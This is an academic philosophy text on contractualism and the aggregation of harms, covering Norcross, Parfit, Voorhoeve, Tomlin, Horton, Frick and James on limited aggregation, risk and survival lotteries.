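Contractualists could use this idea to protect the young man. They could say that the patients' need for his organs is not relevant to whether the surgeon may kill him, because the patients have no claim to the benefits of his death. In Switch, the five workmen's reasons would still count, since they can be saved without using the man on the side track. But needing a heart, unlike missing part of a football match, is not trivial. If that need is irrelevant, it must be because of the patients' relation to the young man and his body.

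Scanlon accepts that relevance is, broadly speaking, a moral question. He thinks this is not circular as long as contractualists can use their own test to decide what is relevant, though he allows that they may not always be able to. In Transplant, they would have to compare the young man's reasons for wanting control over his body with the patients' reasons for wanting to live. Scanlon concedes that such judgements may seem much less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain. Most people are surer that the surgeon may not kill than of how to make that comparison.

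## Limits on adding up smaller harms

Scanlon says that a viewer's enjoyment is not relevant while somebody is in agony, so he needs a line between harms that add up and those that do not. Anyone who believes in a threshold for killing but will not count headaches towards it needs such a line too. Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that consequentialists cannot draw one.

### From one death to ten billion headaches

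The argument goes from death to headaches in small steps. Suppose that, at each step, a hundred cases of the lesser harm are worse than one case of the greater.

1. One death is less bad than 100 severe mutilations.
2. 100 severe mutilations are less bad than 10,000 broken legs.
3. 10,000 broken legs are less bad than 1 million broken ankles.
4. 1 million broken ankles are less bad than 100 million sprained ankles.
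5. 100 million sprained ankles are less bad than 10 billion mild headaches.
6. If X is less bad than Y, and Y is less bad than Z, then X is less bad than Z.
7. So one death is less bad than 10 billion mild headaches.
8. We may do whatever has the least bad outcome.
9. So we may kill an innocent person if that is the only way to prevent 10 billion mild headaches.

Lines 7 and 9 are conclusions, and critics can deny any of the other lines. Norcross also gives a shorter version that has two steps, from one death to a million broken legs and from a million broken legs to ten billion headaches.

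Line 8 is the easiest to deny. As Norcross accepts, a deontologist can agree that the world would be better without the headaches and still hold that nobody may kill to get rid of them. But a constraint on killing does not settle whether a doctor should save a life or cure the headaches, so anyone who thinks she should save the life has to block the argument before it reaches line 7.

A critic who denies one of the first five lines has to claim that no number of the lesser harms could outweigh the greater one. If the critic says only that a hundred is too few, Norcross can put in a larger number. The claim seems most plausible for death, but Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. It is even harder to believe the claim further down the list, for example that no number of sprained ankles could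 outweigh one broken ankle.

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways of expressing such a break mathematically. One is to treat death as infinitely bad. Then two deaths are no worse than one, and no number of people facing paralysis could outweigh a single death. The other is to cap the total badness of any number of headaches below the badness of one death, so that each extra headache adds less than the one before. If more serious harms are also capped, then once we are saving enough people from a severe disability, saving one more adds almost nothing. It would then be better to save n people from the disability and one person from a headache than to save n + 1 people from the disability, which is hard to accept.

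That leaves line 6, the claim that "less bad than" is transitive. Larry Temkin, developing an example by Stuart Rachels, argued that it is not. He compared a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of excruciating torture. In each later life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long as in the one before, until the last life contains only the discomfort of a hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before it, yet the last seems better than the first.

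Norcross replies that we cannot trust our reaction to the last comparison. After 24 doublings the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, and nobody can imagine a life of that length. Two years of torture is the same fraction of such a life as about 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. Nobody can picture ten billion headaches either, so our confidence that they could never outweigh a life may be misplaced.

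Giving up transitivity also creates a practical problem. Norcross imagines a three-car trolley approaching a three-way fork. The driver can send all three cars left, killing one person, down the middle, breaking a million people's legs, or right, giving ten billion people mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all these harms occur. Suppose one death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death. Then whichever track the driver chooses for the cars, he should have chosen another.

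Norcross adds that we already seem to trade lives for convenience, since we sometimes raise speed limits knowing that a few more people will die. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a similar argument with only two steps. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of death. The second is that it is better for them to run this risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. Both arguments replace a certain death with small risks to many people, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks that this difference matters.

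### Parfit's thousand patients

The first step in Norcross's chain fails under Scanlon's original one-against-one test, which requires us to prevent one death rather than any number of mutilations. Parfit thought this requirement went much too far.

Parfit, in *Responses*, imagines a principle that tells doctors to give one person twenty more years of life when they could give five more years to each of a thousand others. The one person would gain more than any of the others. Parfit thinks that the thousand could still reasonably reject the principle, because together they would lose 5,000 years. Taurek would answer that no single person loses 5,000 years. But even people who are not persuaded by the total may doubt that one person should get all the extra years.

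In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls Scanlon's rule the Individualist Restriction and tests it with two cases. Jack and a number of others are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives.

| | If the doctors do nothing | If they treat Jack alone | If they choose the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack lives to 30, the others to 70 | Everyone lives to 70 | Jack lives to 30, the others to 75 |
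| Case Two | Everyone lives to 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone, including Jack, lives to 35 |

In both cases, Jack would gain forty years from his own treatment, and each of the others would gain five from the alternative. Scanlon's restriction therefore favours Jack, even against a million people. Parfit finds this fairly plausible in Case One if there are eight, twelve or twenty others, but clearly false in Case Two. Everyone in Case Two would die at 30 without treatment, so treating Jack alone would leave a million people to die as young as he would have. With only seven others, the shared treatment would give the same total benefit as Jack's, since eight people would gain five years each, and it would spread the benefit more fairly. Parfit would prefer it even with six others, or perhaps fewer.

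Parfit concludes that Scanlon misdiagnosed the utilitarian's mistake. He thinks utilitarians are right that numbers count, but wrong that the distribution of benefits and burdens doesn't matter. He therefore argues that contractualists should let people object on behalf of a group, and should treat the claims of people who are worse off as stronger. He calls the second idea the Contractualist Priority View.

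Case Two is a powerful objection to a complete ban on adding up. Scanlon later remarked that the part of his book on aggregation had seemed to him the least satisfactory (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). But giving priority to the worse off does not stop Norcross's chain. If a dying person's claim counts ten times as much because they are so badly off, it takes ten times as many headaches to outweigh it. Anyone who accepts Parfit's verdict about the thousand patients, and still thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh a life, needs a different kind of limit.

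### Counting only relevant claims

Scanlon had suggested one in 1998. We may take numbers into account, he wrote, if the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally relevant to the greater one. Kamm defended a similar Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five parts:

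1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if we cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off its holder would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

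Suppose, for illustration, that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from paralysis 25, and from a mild headache 0.001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim against it. A claim competing with a claim to be saved from death then needs a strength of at least 20 to be relevant.

| Choice | Is the second group's claim relevant? | Relevant totals | Whom to save |
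|---|---|---|---|
| One from death or five from death | Yes | 100 against 500 | The five |
| One from death or N from paralysis | Yes | 100 against 25N | The N, if there are at least five |
| One from death or N from a headache | No | 100 against 0 | The one, whatever N is |

Without the fourth part, 100,001 headaches would outweigh the death. The fourth part requires us to set all the headaches aside before we start adding, so even a trillion of them would not outweigh the death.

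The cut-off at a fifth is arbitrary. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) offers a principled way to set it. Suppose you have medicine that could either prevent your own paralysis or cure a stranger's fatal illness. You may keep it, though giving it to the stranger would be admirable. But you may not keep it if all it would do for you is prevent a mild headache. Morality allows each of us some partiality towards ourselves, and a claim is relevant if this partiality would let its holder put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. A mild headache is therefore not relevant when someone else's life is at stake, because even the person with the headache would have to agree that the dying person comes first.

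John Halstead objects that such modifications are ad hoc unless they have support beyond the verdicts they are meant to produce. Voorhoeve replies that philosophers always adjust principles and verdicts to each other, and that the cut-off rests on a real moral difference. This is a good answer, because our judgements about what someone may do with their own medicine are separate from our judgements about large groups. But a doctor has no special attachment to any of the patients, so it is unclear why a patient's permission to favour himself should affect what the doctor does. Voorhoeve needs only the idea that the doctor should not ignore a claim that its holder may press, which is weaker than Taurek's premise that the doctor may choose whatever the patient may.

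An online survey reported by Voorhoeve provides some evidence that other people share these verdicts. The 532 respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4 per cent thought that both could, and 31 per cent thought that neither could, which suggests that even philosophers disagree about how far to add up smaller harms. Voorhoeve acknowledges that people with an interest in the question were probably more likely to answer.

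The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that the principle seems to condemn public health systems for treating minor ailments, as they do, while anyone is dying. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that people may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them, in which case nobody loses life-saving treatment. In Oregon in 1990, however, the budget for poor patients was largely fixed, and the public was outraged when officials ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective. The outrage fits the principle, but it also fits the view that no number of lesser harms can outweigh a death.

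### A third option

Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, every link in Norcross's chain is correct as advice about whom to save when choosing between two groups, but the conclusion does not follow from the links. Rejecting that inference is less drastic than denying that "less bad than" is transitive. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On limited aggregation* that even utilitarians should not expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Suppose a prize can go to one of three candidates. Everyone else would be happiest if A won, then B, then C, but C would be miserable to lose to A in particular. A utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

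The difficulty returns when all three groups need help at once. Voorhoeve supposes that we can save one person from death, a thousand people from paralysis, or a billion people from losing a finger. A lost finger is relevant to paralysis but not to death. If the dying person were not there, we should save the billion fingers. But because that person is there, the fingers do not count, and we should save the thousand from paralysis. So the dying person's presence changes whom we should save, even though we let that person die either way.

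Critics find this perplexing, since a rescuer would have to find out whether the dying person could be saved while knowing that she would not save that person. Voorhoeve replies with a case in which a request changes what you should do even though you turn it down. You have a spare room. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but is not your duty, and you have decided against it. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you remember promising that he could. You may not refuse him just to keep the flat to yourself, but you may refuse him in order to take in the asylum seeker. Since you will lose your privacy either way, you take in the asylum seeker, which does more good.

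This shows that an option we reject can still matter because it rules out another. But that is less reassuring to the billion people who lose their fingers out of respect for someone who is about to die. If that person had died an hour earlier, we would have saved all their fingers.

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) adds a further problem. Without your medicine, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. In pairwise comparisons, limited aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. You are in fog between two of the islands, and you can reach the nearer at once or the farther after a stressful delay. Three possibilities are equally likely: A is nearer and B farther, B is nearer and C farther, or C is nearer and A farther.

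Under limited aggregation, you should sail to the farther island in each of these situations, so it seems you should do so without waiting for the fog to clear. But each islander has a one in three chance of rescue whichever rule you follow, and if you go to the farther island the rescue comes late. Every islander would therefore prefer that you go to the nearer one. Kowalczyk thinks that defenders of limited aggregation must either ignore this unanimous preference or reject the advice they would give in every possible situation. Some defenders would judge claims by people's prospects, and others by what finally happens to them. Joe Horton has raised other objections based on risk and repeated decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that these objections rest on a faulty assumption about how choices made at different times should fit together.

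### When the groups are mixed

Tomlin finds the replies about third options convincing but raises a different objection. In the examples so far, everyone within a group faces the same harm. This is rarely true in hospitals and shipwrecks, and when it isn't, the fourth part of the principle is ambiguous. We can compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, which Tomlin calls anchoring by competition, or with the strongest claim on either side, which he calls anchoring by strength. He supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are not relevant to death.

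The first case concerns anchoring by competition. Group A contains one dying person, and group B contains ten people facing severe impairment, whose combined claims only just outweigh the dying person's. We should save B. Now one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion such people join B. The newcomer's claim counts because it competes with claims against severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because they compete with a claim against death. The one extra claim in A can therefore be enough to make it the group we should save, even though a billion people in B have exactly the same claim.

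Anchoring by strength avoids this because it treats equal claims alike, but it fails in another case. A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment, and anchoring by strength implies that they should save the 100. On the way, they learn that someone in that group is also dying. The view now implies that they should save the ten instead, because mild impairments don't count when a death is at stake, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death. The threat of death therefore weakens the case for helping the group that faces it.

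Tomlin tries other rules, including one on which a claim that counts anywhere makes every equal claim count too. Suppose we can save either a dying person or a vast crowd of people facing mild impairments. Limited aggregation is supposed to favor the dying person. But if one person facing a mild impairment joins the dying person, the newcomer's claim is relevant to the crowd's, so the crowd's claims now count as well, and we save the crowd instead. Tomlin suspects that every rule will fail in one of two ways. A rule that compares claims by more than one standard will treat equal claims unequally, and a rule that uses a single standard will sometimes make a group less worth saving when a claim is added to it.

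Van Gils answers by dropping the assumption that we must decide which claims count before weighing them. Under the proposal, Sequential Claims-Matching, whether a claim counts depends on which claims we match it with. In one version, which van Gils developed with Tomlin, we begin by matching claims with the strongest competing ones. In the lifeboat case, the death uses up the severe impairments, which leaves nobody to oppose the 100 people with mild impairments, so the crew should keep going. In the other case, the ten severe impairments outweigh the death, and the billion mild impairments then outweigh the single one, so we should still save B. This solves both of Tomlin's main cases, although van Gils recognises that we still have to decide how to match the claims and what to do with partial leftovers.

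### Horton's dilemma

The order of matching matters a great deal. In 2018 Horton presented what he called a fatal dilemma for views that add up only some claims. Hart (2024) sets it out with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. The four levels of harm are death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Two harms at one level balance one harm at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels higher. So four lost limbs balance a death, four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, and lost fingers never count against a death.

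| Choice | Patients in the first ward | Patients in the second ward | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 facing death | 5 facing loss of a limb | B |
| C or D | 100 facing paraplegia | 1,000 facing loss of a finger | D |
| A or D | 1 facing death | 1,000 facing loss of a finger | A |
| C or B | 100 facing paraplegia | 5 facing loss of a limb | C |

Now the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and we can save only one of the merged wards. Suppose we save B and D. If the choice had been between A and D alone, we would have saved A. Adding C's hundred people facing paraplegia to A, and B's five people facing the loss of a limb to D, made us switch to D's side, even though A's side gained more people with worse injuries. This is the first horn of the dilemma. Matching claims from the strongest down leads to it, because the limb claims defeat the death claim and the finger claims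 then defeat the paraplegia claims.

Suppose instead that we save A and C. Then we choose two wards together that we would have passed over for B and D in separate choices, although nobody's injuries have changed. Horton illustrated this second horn of the dilemma with two pairs of buttons, one for A or B and one for C or D. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should press B and then D, but if they were slightly longer, you could press A and C together.

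Hart thinks the second horn is tolerable and that we can avoid the first, which is devastating. The last two rows of the table show why nobody can avoid the second. A beats D and C beats B, so if we save B and D after the merger, two losing wards have again beaten two winning ones. Whichever merged ward we choose, we contradict one pair of separate verdicts. Since we face the second horn either way, we should save A and C and at least avoid the first. Someone who adds up all harms avoids both horns, but on these assumptions would let a man die to save nine fingers.

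To make the second horn tolerable, Hart points out that parts often affect each other's value when we combine them. A football team can be better than its opponents in every position and still lose because the other players work better together. Similarly, the claims in a merged ward compete with claims that they did not compete with before. Hart replies to the button example that the length of your arms is irrelevant. However you press the buttons, you are making two decisions if you can choose freely within each pair, but only one if saving B prevents you from saving C. This is a fair reply to Horton's example, but it still lets a hospital administrator decide who lives by deciding who shares a ward.

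Steuwer's repair, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, combines local matching with a veto. We balance relevant claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and any left over decide whom we save. But anyone with a strong claim may veto counting any type of claim that is irrelevant to theirs, if counting it would prevent their rescue. In the merged wards, the dying man can veto counting the claims of those who would lose fingers. The death and the limbs then roughly balance each other, nothing opposes the hundred cases of paraplegia, and we save A and C. In the lifeboat case, the dying person has no reason to use the veto, because the mild impairments are on the same side and help to bring the boat.

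The veto expresses the appeal of limited aggregation better than Tomlin's rules do, because it belongs to a particular person and protects that person. Hart nevertheless argues that Steuwer's view falls on a version of the first horn, and prefers Match by Closeness, a rule that pairs claims with those nearest to them in strength. In the merged wards, we would match the lost limbs with the paraplegia rather than the death, so no relevant claim is left to oppose the dying man's. Hart adds that this gives people better explanations, since it is easier to accept being left paraplegic because doctors are saving others from a similar harm than because they are saving fingers.

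So there are consistent ways to limit aggregation, as long as we accept that groups whose claims prevail when considered separately can lose when their claims are considered together. Norcross would say that this is too much to accept, and that we accept it only to protect an intuition about numbers we cannot imagine. But his view requires us to let someone die so that enough people can avoid a headache, and most people who consider the choice find that harder to believe than Hart's result about the wards.

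### One kind of harm

In Transplant, everyone stands to lose their life, so there are no smaller harms to set aside. With the figures above, the five patients' claims come to 500 and the young man's to 100. Both ways of anchoring give these totals, because the strongest claim is a death in both. If we match claims, the young man's balances one patient's and leaves four, and Steuwer's veto excludes nobody. If we treated the operation simply as a choice about whom to save, each of these rules would require the surgeon to operate. At most, the limit would stop the surgeon from killing the young man to cure headaches. The surgeon could still kill him to prevent five cases of paralysis, whose claims come to 125.

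Defenders of limited aggregation can add a constraint that rules out these killings. Steuwer defends his rule only for choices about saving people, not for choices about harming them.

A contractualist might still try to protect the young man by arguing that being killed for one's organs is so much worse than dying for lack of one that the patients' claims do not count against his. If claims must be at least a fifth as strong as his to count, his would have to be more than five times as strong as each patient's. But then no number of patients could justify killing him, not even five million. If his claim were weaker than that, the patients' claims would count, and five of them together would at least equal his. Lowering the cut-off to a thousandth would leave room for a threshold, but never one above a thousand patients, because if his claim were more than a thousand times as strong as each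 of theirs, theirs would not count.

Voorhoeve's test suggests another way to exclude the patients' claims. Morality allows you to favour yourself enough to keep your own medicine while a stranger dies, but not enough to kill a stranger to get a heart. None of the five could permissibly take the young man's organs for himself, so perhaps none of them has a claim that the surgeon should count. This would protect the young man against any number of patients, but only because we already believe that they may not kill him, and not because of the size of anyone's loss. It might also forbid the bystander to turn the trolley in Switch, if a workman on the main track may not save himself by sending it towards somebody else.

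## Risk, lotteries and objections made in advance

In the cases so far, we know before anyone acts who will die. Most decisions that lead to deaths are made without this knowledge. A government that permits air travel or orders a new bridge can be nearly sure that the policy will kill somebody, but it cannot say whom. Contractualists want to permit at least some of these policies, and the obvious way is to treat a small chance of death as a much weaker objection than death itself. Critics think this would also permit surgeons to kill one person to save several, provided they chose their victims at random, because nobody would then have more than a small chance of being killed.

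### One death against all air travel

Ex ante contractualists judge an objection by a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If a policy gives someone a probability p of suffering a harm of size h, their objection has strength p × h. Ex post contractualists judge it by what actually happens, so whoever suffers the harm can object with full strength h, however unlikely the harm was. Both then compare objections in pairs, as in Scanlon's original test.

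Elizabeth Ashford examined the ex post version in a 2003 article on how demanding Scanlon's theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism adapts an example that draws on that article. Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life. He lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about, and debris from an aeroplane kills him. Judged ex post, his objection to air travel is that he died, while a traveller's objection to a ban is only that journeys would take longer. One death is therefore enough to rule out flying. In a large population, driving and building will also kill somebody sooner or later, so contractualists would have to forbid them too.

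Contractualists can permit driving if they judge objections ex ante. A city dweller has a very small chance of dying in a traffic accident and is almost certain to gain a great deal from a lifetime of cars and deliveries. But suppose a policy gives each of N people an expected benefit b and a probability p of a harm of size h. The policy is good for each of them in expectation if b is greater than p × h, which is also the condition for it to be good for the group in total. In that case, contractualists give the same advice as an economist who adds up everyone's expected gains and losses.

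In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Barbara Fried, a legal scholar at Stanford, presents this as a dilemma. She argues that the ex ante version returns to aggregation by a different route, at least where risks and benefits are evenly spread. The ex post version, in her view, forbids too much, because somebody can veto almost every action, a result the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". The return to aggregation is embarrassing because, as *So severe and close restraint* describes the debate, critics of cost-benefit analysis recommend contractualism as the alternative that does not sacrifice some people's interests for the greater benefit of others.

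Jeb does not fit the formula because he gains nothing from aeroplanes, so for him b is zero. He can object to flying even before anything has fallen on him. Pairwise comparison may still go against him, since his objection to a one in ten million chance of death is weaker than a frequent traveller's objection to a ban. The encyclopedia suggests the kinder answer of testing a broader principle. Jeb does benefit from a general freedom to live as one chooses, even when this exposes others to small risks. A ban on every activity that might hurt someone who dislikes it could easily extend to farming.

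### Ambulances

Many contractualists have tried to avoid the dilemma by judging certain harms ex post and uncertain ones ex ante. Fried thinks this is how Scanlon can say that we should stop a football broadcast to rescue Jones from the transmitter room, yet allow a company to build transmission towers that will probably injure some workers just as badly. She objects that no harm is quite certain. Someone who points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger might have forgotten to load it. How certain a harm seems also depends on how we describe the act. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, we can describe the same programme as exposing each of them to a tiny risk or as killing about ten of them.

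Kamm's ambulance cases show why people want the distinction anyway. Suppose a town lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts this policy, since everyone is more likely to need the ambulance than to be hit by it. Now suppose the town also forbids an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian whenever the five patients would die if the driver braked. Kamm rejects this rule. Accepting the risk in advance was in the pedestrian's interest, but it no longer is by the time the driver sees her, and the driver would be killing her deliberately. In both cases one person dies for every five who live, as in Transplant.

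Fried asks why a person's later answer should count for more than her earlier one. Suppose Jane agrees that rescuers should save the larger group, then withdraws her agreement on learning that she is in the smaller one. She is the same person both times, so respect for individuals does not settle which answer to follow. This is a fair challenge, because following the earlier answer gives everyone, including Jane, the better chance of survival.

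Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, accepts the ex ante version and tries to show that it does not reduce to adding up. He thinks principles have to guide people by what they can know. The risk that I will kill someone on a trip to the shops may be too small for me to consider, but a regulator who can foresee thousands of such trips may have to consider it. This partly answers Fried's complaint about the two descriptions of a vaccine, because different people may be responsible for acting on each.

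James treats the ambulance the same way. If the town is justified in exempting ambulances from the traffic rules, we cannot expect the driver to avoid creating dangerous situations. If a moment of carelessness then kills somebody, only the carelessness is unjustified, not the speeding that made it fatal. A driver who sees the pedestrian in time faces a different choice, which the exemption does not settle.

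### Vaccines, miners and glass boxes

Johann Frick developed the ex ante version most fully. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), he tried to take account of how many people are affected without adding their claims together. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are given one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Prospects of each child | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
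| First | Certain survival with one paralysed leg | A million children each with a paralysed leg |
| Second | A 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | About 1,000 deaths among children whom nobody can identify |
| Third | Certain full health for 999,000 and certain death for the rest | The deaths of 1,000 children whom the doctors can name |

Judged ex post, the first vaccine is better than the second, because some child will almost certainly die under the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this judgement is mistaken. Suppose Ann were the only child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so if we choose the second vaccine, we can tell each of them that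 we did what was best for them given what we knew. Frick's test rejects the third vaccine because we could not say this to the thousand named children if we chose it.

This is a persuasive defence of the second vaccine that does not require adding up different people's losses, but it depends heavily on whether we know who the people are. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him fire either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose stronger glass will stop the bullets. In the second case, splinters will permanently disfigure all 25 hostages, lowering the quality of their lives from 10 to 9.5.

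If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists tell you to save her, because death is far worse than disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Letting the villain fire at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and letting him fire at the strong boxes gives 9.52. So Frick's view requires you to let one person die to spare 25 others their scars. With only 20 people in the strong boxes, the two options would have equal expected value. Rüger finds it incredible that making the boxes opaque should reverse the verdict, and thinks that letting the number of scars decide is the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

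In another of Frick's cases, Jones is a miner who will die in a shaft unless we spend a large sum on rescuing him. The same money would make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and saving two lives on average. Frick's test favours Jones, because he faces certain death and each future miner would miss out on only a two-point reduction in risk. With 1,000 future miners, the test still favours Jones, although about twenty more of them would die. Frick admits that this goes too far and says that contractualists must sometimes let other principles decide, such as concern about the loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could excuse their own bad verdicts in the same way.

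### A lottery in a population of a million

Suppose that 500 people in a population of one million die each year because they can't get an organ. The government proposes a scheme like Harris's survival lottery, in which doctors kill 100 people chosen at random and use their organs to save all 500.

| Each year | Without the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths for want of an organ | 500 | 0 |
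| People killed for their organs | 0 | 100 |
| Each person's risk of dying in one of these ways | 500 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Strongest objection, judged ex ante | A risk of 500 in a million | A risk of 100 in a million |
| Strongest objection, judged ex post | Death, for 500 people | Death, for 100 people |

Over fifty years, the lottery would reduce a person's risk of dying in one of these ways from about 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If everyone faces the same risks, nobody has an ex ante objection to the lottery, and everyone has an ex ante objection to going without it. Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, who needs a veil of ignorance, these people know who they are and are uncertain only about the future.

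In real life the risks would be unequal. Suppose half the population lives healthily and has a yearly risk of organ failure of only 50 in a million, while the other half has a risk of 950 in a million. The total is still 500 deaths. The lottery raises the healthy half's risk to 100 in a million, so they now have an objection based on an added risk of 50 in a million. But if the government abandoned the scheme, the risk to each of the others would rise by 850 in a million. Comparing one person with one other therefore still favours the lottery.

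The result gets worse if we apply the test on the day of a draw, when we know who the patients are. A patient who needs a heart will certainly die without one, while every healthy person has about a one in a million chance of being the donor. The patient's claim is about a million times stronger than anyone's objection. That claim would justify the draw even if the donor's organs saved only that patient, and it would justify killing ten people at random to save one named patient, since a risk of ten in a million is still very small. Frick could block this by appealing to the greater loss of life, as he does in the case of the miners, but that principle supports the yearly lottery, which kills 100 people and saves 500.

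The ex post version does not clearly forbid the lottery either. People die whatever the government decides, and each loses a life, so the strongest objections on each side are equal. If the larger number breaks the tie, it favors the lottery, because 500 people can object to having no lottery and only 100 can object to having one. According to the critics' dilemma, contractualism either prohibits every risk or permits what cost-benefit analysis permits. But in the lottery, both versions permit the killing unless the people selected can object to something besides their deaths.

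### Scanlon's forced experiments

Scanlon saw part of this danger in 1998. He considered a principle that would let doctors force a few randomly chosen people into painful or dangerous medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. If an improbable harm makes only a weak objection, this principle would be hard to reject, because each person is unlikely to be chosen. Scanlon refused to discount the objection because he thought the probability of harm should determine how careful an agent has to be, not how strongly the person who suffers it can complain. So a builder may proceed after taking adequate precautions against an accident, but precautions can't justify a doctor who forces someone into an experiment, because the doctor does so deliberately.

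This rules out experiments that would spare many people a minor illness, because the subjects have much more to lose than anyone else. It is less helpful against the organ lottery, where we can't discount the patients' deaths either. The distinction between accidents and deliberate harm might help more, but contractualists would have to explain why people object so strongly to deliberate harm when the result is the same. Scanlon has since given up the purely ex post view, partly because of an early version of Frick's article, according to Rüger.

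### Control of one's body

James keeps the ex ante test but denies that the odds always matter. He imagines that a forced experimentation lottery is the only reliable way to achieve medical advances that would save millions of lives. Here too, he thinks the question is how much our interest in deciding what happens to our own bodies weighs against the chance to save lives, rather than how likely anyone is to be harmed. The question is also whether this interest has a "silencing role", which means that it removes the force of an opposing reason instead of outweighing it. If it silences the benefits of the lottery, the fall in everyone's risk from 500 to 100 in a million gives the government no reason to hold the lottery.

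This is the complaint about being on call again, made by everyone in the population. It suits lotteries because the loss of control is not a matter of chance. Only 100 people die in a year, but the state claims the right to use all million bodies. James describes an execution lottery with two stages, the first to decide whether anyone will die and the second to decide who. The odds at the first stage are so low that the lottery has never reached the second. Nobody has been killed, but people living under the lottery could still complain that the state may kill them if they are selected.

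An exemption for ambulances involves no similar claim. The rescue requires clear roads, which a pedestrian who stays at home does not obstruct, but the lottery requires somebody's heart. This is also why Jeb's answer does not carry over to the lottery. He shares other people's freedom to fly, whereas a person selected in the lottery has to give up the freedom to go on living.

James therefore permits officials to add up costs and benefits only on certain conditions:

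- People in general must benefit in advance from letting officials decide in this way.
- Nobody may have a reasonable complaint against the particular risk that the policy imposes on them.
- The decision must belong to an institution with a suitable mandate, such as a health service dividing its budget. Within such an institution, James allows small benefits to many people to count against a much larger benefit to one.
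- Where dangerous work is concerned, it matters whether workers chose the risk and had adequate alternatives. Safety standards must also keep improving as far as is reasonably affordable.

James's conditions permit the second vaccine and the speeding ambulance. The organ lottery meets the first condition but fails the second, if the complaint about control is as strong as James suggests. His conditions show where cost-benefit analysis has to stop, but the argument against the lottery depends entirely on that complaint.

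If control of one's body is merely important, saving enough lives will outweigh it. Suppose that organ failure killed 50,000 of every million people each year, and the lottery saved them all by killing 10,000. Each person's yearly risk would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and many people might gladly agree to make their bodies available in return. If control silences all other reasons, the lottery is wrong even then, and even when it is the only way to save millions. James leaves open how far the silencing goes.

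Complete silencing also runs into a problem that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises for theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. Such theories need a rule for cases where it is uncertain whether a reason applies. Suppose a hospital programme will save thousands of lives but has a one in a billion chance of leading to a forced operation. If that chance is enough to silence the benefits, the theory is absurdly demanding. If only certainty is enough, the theory never applies, because nothing is certain. If the threshold is somewhere in between, two programmes may each fall below it and be permissible, although the two together would exceed it and be forbidden.

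James has a partial defence. The lottery creates a risk that someone will lose control of their body, but it also takes some control from everyone as soon as it begins. The hospital programme does not do this, so its benefits can still count. That seems right, but it makes the silencing reason a complaint about what officials are authorised to do. We would then have to ask why the authority to kill is so much worse than the higher risk of dying without it.

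### Lotteries that settle in stages who will be harmed

Frick accepts that good prospects in advance cannot justify everything done later, and he proposes a "decomposition test". We break a policy down into the acts it will require and check that each is justifiable to everyone at the time somebody has to perform it. If we know in advance that the policy will require an act that fails this check, the policy fails too, however good everyone's prospects were when it began.

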